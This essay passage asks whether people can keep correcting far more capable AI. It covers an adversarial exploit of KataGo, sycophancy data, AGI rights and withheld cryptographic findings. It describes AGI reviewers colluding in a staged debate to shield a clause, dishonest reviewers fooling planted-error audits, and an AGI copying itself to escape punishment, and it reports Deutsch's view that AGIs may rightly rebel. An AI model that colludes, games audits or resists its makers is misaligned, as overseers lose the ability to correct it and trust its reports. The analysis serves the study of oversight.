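This program played so badly by ordinary standards that amateurs could beat it. Its best strategy was to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then slowly surround it. KataGo played as though the ring was safe until it was too late to save it. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help.

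The weakness has been hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defenses: training KataGo on positions that illustrate the attack, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different kind of neural network. Some stopped the original attack, but none stopped newly trained attackers, most of which found variations on the ring.

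A system can be far better than people overall and still make mistakes that people can exploit. This seriously weakens the view that a large capability gap leaves the weaker side with nothing to contribute. But a machine found this mistake, by playing a huge number of games against a copy of KataGo. Professionals had studied with programs like KataGo for years without noticing it. The researchers also knew at once when KataGo had lost, whereas people may argue for years about whether a banking law has failed. And KataGo learns nothing from a game it has just lost, so Pelrine could keep using the same trick, while an AGI might not give people a second chance.

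The program that attacked KataGo needed much less computing power than KataGo's training did. This suggests that people might get useful criticism of an AGI from narrow tools that search for failures and are otherwise not very clever. The tools would still need a copy of the AGI to practice on, and its owner might refuse to provide one.

### Where the shoe pinches

People also learn some things about a policy by living under it. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), the American philosopher John Dewey observed that the person who wears a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. He concluded that experts who govern without hearing from the public lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve.

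Suppose an AGI writes a banking law that leads a bank to close the only branch in a village. A shopkeeper there now spends two hours on a bus every time she deposits her takings. She may not know what the law should have said, but she can report a problem the AGI didn't account for, however much more capable it is than her.

But her advantage could shrink. An AGI with access to bus timetables and bank records might predict her complaint before she made it. She would then supply at most data, and the AGI would decide how much her two hours mattered. People also can't feel every harm, such as lead in drinking water, which it usually takes an expert to notice.

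A superior mind might not listen to the shopkeeper at all, but Kobayashi gives it a selfish reason to tolerate her in *Artificial Intelligence and Society*, a series of essays for a Japanese economic research institute. He is writing about humans whose intelligence AI has enhanced, though much of his argument would apply to AGIs. He argues that however clever these enhanced humans became, they would still understand the world only approximately, and would know this. They would therefore expect that ordinary people might come up with something that affected them, and would do better to let those people live freely than to wipe them out.

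Kobayashi makes the same argument about animals and plants, which people have reason to preserve because some may yield new drugs. This comparison weakens his case for an open society, because a drug company that wants to protect a rain forest has no reason to consult the animals in it. Minds that knew they were fallible would have a reason to keep a variety of people around, but they would listen to people's criticism only if it was often worth hearing. People also know that they are fallible, yet they have driven many species to extinction. Kobayashi concedes that superior minds might follow some line of reasoning he can't understand and decide to exploit or eradicate ordinary people. He replies that this prediction is fallible too, which is true but gives little reassurance.

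### A debate that only looks like one

If AGIs constantly corrected people but people could only rarely show AGIs their mistakes, people would depend on AGIs to criticize other AGIs. People would also need some way to tell whether the AGIs were really doing it.

Two AGIs might review the banking law and raise 60 objections, and parliament might amend the law to meet 20 of them. An honest review could easily produce this result, but so could two AGIs that both wanted to protect one clause and argued vigorously about everything else. The dishonest review would still improve the law in 20 places, which would make people more inclined to trust the clause that nobody had attacked.

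Drafters can test reviewers by planting errors. Suppose they secretly add 20 mistakes to the law, and the reviewers find 15 of them along with 60 genuine mistakes. If the planted mistakes are about as hard to find as the genuine ones, the reviewers are finding about three-quarters of the genuine ones too. The law therefore had about 60 / 0.75 = 80 genuine mistakes, and about 20 remain.

Planting mistakes works well with honest reviewers, but it can't show whether reviewers are honest. Dishonest ones could report every planted mistake and still say nothing about the clause. They might also recognize the planted mistakes, since those are the kind that humans think of. The drafters could ask a third AGI to plant subtler ones, but then they would have to trust that AGI.

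A fake debate would most damage people's grounds for accepting decisions. A depositor who has read 60 objections and 60 answers will reasonably feel that someone has examined the law. If the debate was staged, she has been misled about that and may be less willing to examine the law herself.

### "You're absolutely right"

People may also think they have corrected an AI system when they haven't. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 210 questions about subjects such as health, law and history. They then challenged each answer with stock objections, such as "That's completely false" or "Your reasoning is flawed." An AI judge classified the 32,340 replies. Its labels matched a human expert's on 82 percent of a sample of 320.

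In 85 percent of the replies, the model apologized, praised the user or otherwise spoke as if the user had a point. It openly disagreed in only 2 percent. But it kept its original claim in 65 percent, softened it in 18 percent, dropped it in 15 percent and replaced it in 1.5 percent.

About a third of the replies contained an explicit apology, but 59 percent of these kept the original claim. Replies without an apology kept it 68 percent of the time, so users could infer very little from an apology about whether the model had changed its answer. Whether a model apologized depended more on how forcefully the user objected. Models apologized in 22.5 percent of replies to mild objections and 42.4 percent of replies to strong ones that made the same criticism.

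The models were often right to keep their claims. About 96 percent of their first answers to factual questions were correct, and the objections contained no real reasons. The study therefore doesn't show that models ignore good criticism. To test whether they do, researchers could start from a mix of right and wrong answers and raise both sound and unsound objections. A model that responds to good criticism would change its answer much more often when the objection was sound.

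A model that gave in to every objection would be no better, because its critics would learn nothing about whether they were right. Alnasser and colleagues cite an experiment in which models reversed their answers about 46 percent of the time when asked only "Are you sure?" These reversals made the models less accurate on average.

The 14 models that Alnasser and colleagues tested differed greatly in how often they dropped their claims. GPT-5.2 did so in 0.8 percent of replies, and a small DeepSeek model did so in 40 percent. These differences didn't follow general capability, so they probably reflect differences in training. Developers could presumably train a model to say plainly whether an objection had changed its answer, and why. This would be especially useful because people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI, and those who do argue may think a polite reply means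 they have succeeded.

### Should AGIs be citizens?

Deutsch thinks, partly on moral grounds, that an open society should give AGIs full "human" rights and the same cultural membership as humans. He believes an AGI would be a person, so building one that was compelled to play chess would be like raising a child who couldn't choose their own path. Such an AGI would be entitled to rebel, he says, and sooner or later some would. He doesn't extend this argument to present AI systems, which he thinks can't be harmed by having narrow goals.

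Deutsch also argues that if an AGI's makers block some ideas, they may prevent it from correcting a mistake, including one of their own. In his view, an AGI thinks by guessing and criticizing its guesses, as people do, and nobody can know in advance which guesses it will need. As a warning, he cites prehistory, when he says early societies suppressed new ideas so thoroughly that people made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years.

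This is a good argument against building an AGI that can't consider whether its makers are wrong. Such an AGI would be useless as a critic on the subjects where its makers most needed one. But restricting what an AGI may think is different from restricting what it may do. Parliament could let an AGI criticize any law and still require a human vote to change one. The AGI's ideas would remain available, and people could reject the bad ones before anyone acted on them.

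Deutsch expects some AGIs to be criminals and thinks society could deal with them much as it deals with human criminals. A court could fine an AGI, for example, which would leave it with fewer physical resources. Copying itself to escape punishment would also reduce its resources, because it would have to share its hardware with the copy. He compares current fears about rogue AGIs to old fears that rebellious youths might reject their culture's values.

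Both the court and the comparison assume that people can answer an AGI. A court has to recognize that the AGI did something wrong, however cleverly the AGI defends itself. Adults can tell a teenager why a cruel idea is cruel, and the teenager may eventually agree or show the adults that they were mistaken. Deutsch thinks this mutual criticism would work with AGIs because human brains can think anything an AGI can, given enough speed and memory. If he is wrong, or if people get the speed and memory decades late, AGIs could correct everyone else in society with hardly anyone able to correct them in return.

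Excluding AGIs wouldn't make their arguments any easier to answer. It would limit what they could do with unanswerable arguments, but if AGIs are people, it would also deny them rights for being too clever.

Salmi (2022), in *A democratic way of controlling artificial general intelligence*, avoids this dilemma by imagining AGIs built so that people could answer them. They would have human-like values and something like a conscience, and people would be able to understand their actions and "thoughts". Their opinions would also stay fairly stable, since nobody can form an alliance with an AGI politician that might reprogram itself overnight. There would be many AGIs with different interests, and society as a whole would control critical resources, so it could punish an AGI by reducing its electricity.

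Deutsch would probably object to several of these features, because he wants an AGI to choose its own ideas and methods. The features would help preserve mutual criticism, but Salmi presents them as a thought experiment and doesn't explain how to build them. An AGI whose thoughts are easier to follow may also find fewer of the mistakes that people would have missed. This loss might be small if people could learn the AGI's ideas after seeing them, as the grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's.

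Voting would be difficult even with such AGIs. Salmi asks whether a million copies of one AGI should each have a vote. The copies might all hold the same opinion, and their votes could then reverse a close result. If 30 million people voted and split 51 percent to 49, the margin would be 600,000 votes. Salmi also asks who would control the forums where humans and AGIs debated, since an AGI with political views might run them. He admits that AGIs may be impossible to integrate.

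### Weaknesses that few people may see

Sometimes there are good reasons to have a few people check a finding rather than open it to public criticism. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government and are withholding their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards for quantum-resistant cryptography. Both companies plan to move their own systems to quantum-resistant cryptography by mid-2027.

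The secrecy is understandable, because anyone who could check an attack might also be able to use it. But everyone else has to rely on those who have seen the evidence. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said the agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, but he wouldn't name the algorithms.

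Martin doesn't report whether the British agency repeated the work, and the public can't tell. The agency's agreement adds a great deal if its own mathematicians checked the attack, but little if it relied on the American assessment, as with the followers of Goldman's guru. The two companies' separate discoveries would also be good evidence if they had found the same weaknesses, but it's unclear from the statement whether they did.

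Even experts have had to guess at the details of the attack. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the people who know them are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy, and that academic cryptographers have largely been silent. One respected programmer inferred from the algorithms singled out in the government's guidance that the attack might work on widely used encryption based on elliptic curves. Soghoian fears that panic will lead organizations to rush their upgrades and break important systems. So the models found real errors, but their criticism gave outsiders little basis for deciding for themselves how urgently to act.

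On November 30, by contrast, Anthropic published its evidence for other results, about the mathematics behind the newer standards. It had shared these results with several outside cryptographers two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group that included some of those cryptographers, came out the same day. The group found that using the new attack on the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer, so the attack was no practical threat at present. They used AI models to help make this estimate, but other cryptographers can read the results and dispute it.

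CIRG also urged AI companies to report which systems had resisted their models' attacks and how much effort they had put into each. This is sensible, because surviving an attack is evidence of strength only if somebody made a serious attempt. Popper thought the same about theories, which earn credit by surviving severe tests. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, likewise argues that confidence in cryptography has to rest on rigorous scrutiny. She also thinks responsible disclosure is essential when people need time to protect their systems. (She won a Turing Award for her work on cryptography, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

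Someone can show some evidence without revealing a method, as Frank Cole did when he multiplied his two factors on the blackboard. Someone who could forge digital signatures could prove it by signing a message that the public had chosen, but this would reveal which scheme was weak, and it works only if the attack is practical. The companies could also publish a digital fingerprint of their findings now and the findings themselves once most systems had moved to the new standards. Cryptographers could then check whether the findings were right and use the fingerprint to confirm that the companies hadn't changed them. The joint statement gives no date for publishing anything.

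The few people who have seen these attacks can presumably understand them. If an AGI found a flaw that no expert could understand and nobody could demonstrate, those few would also have to trust the AGI, and publishing the method later wouldn't help anyone check it.
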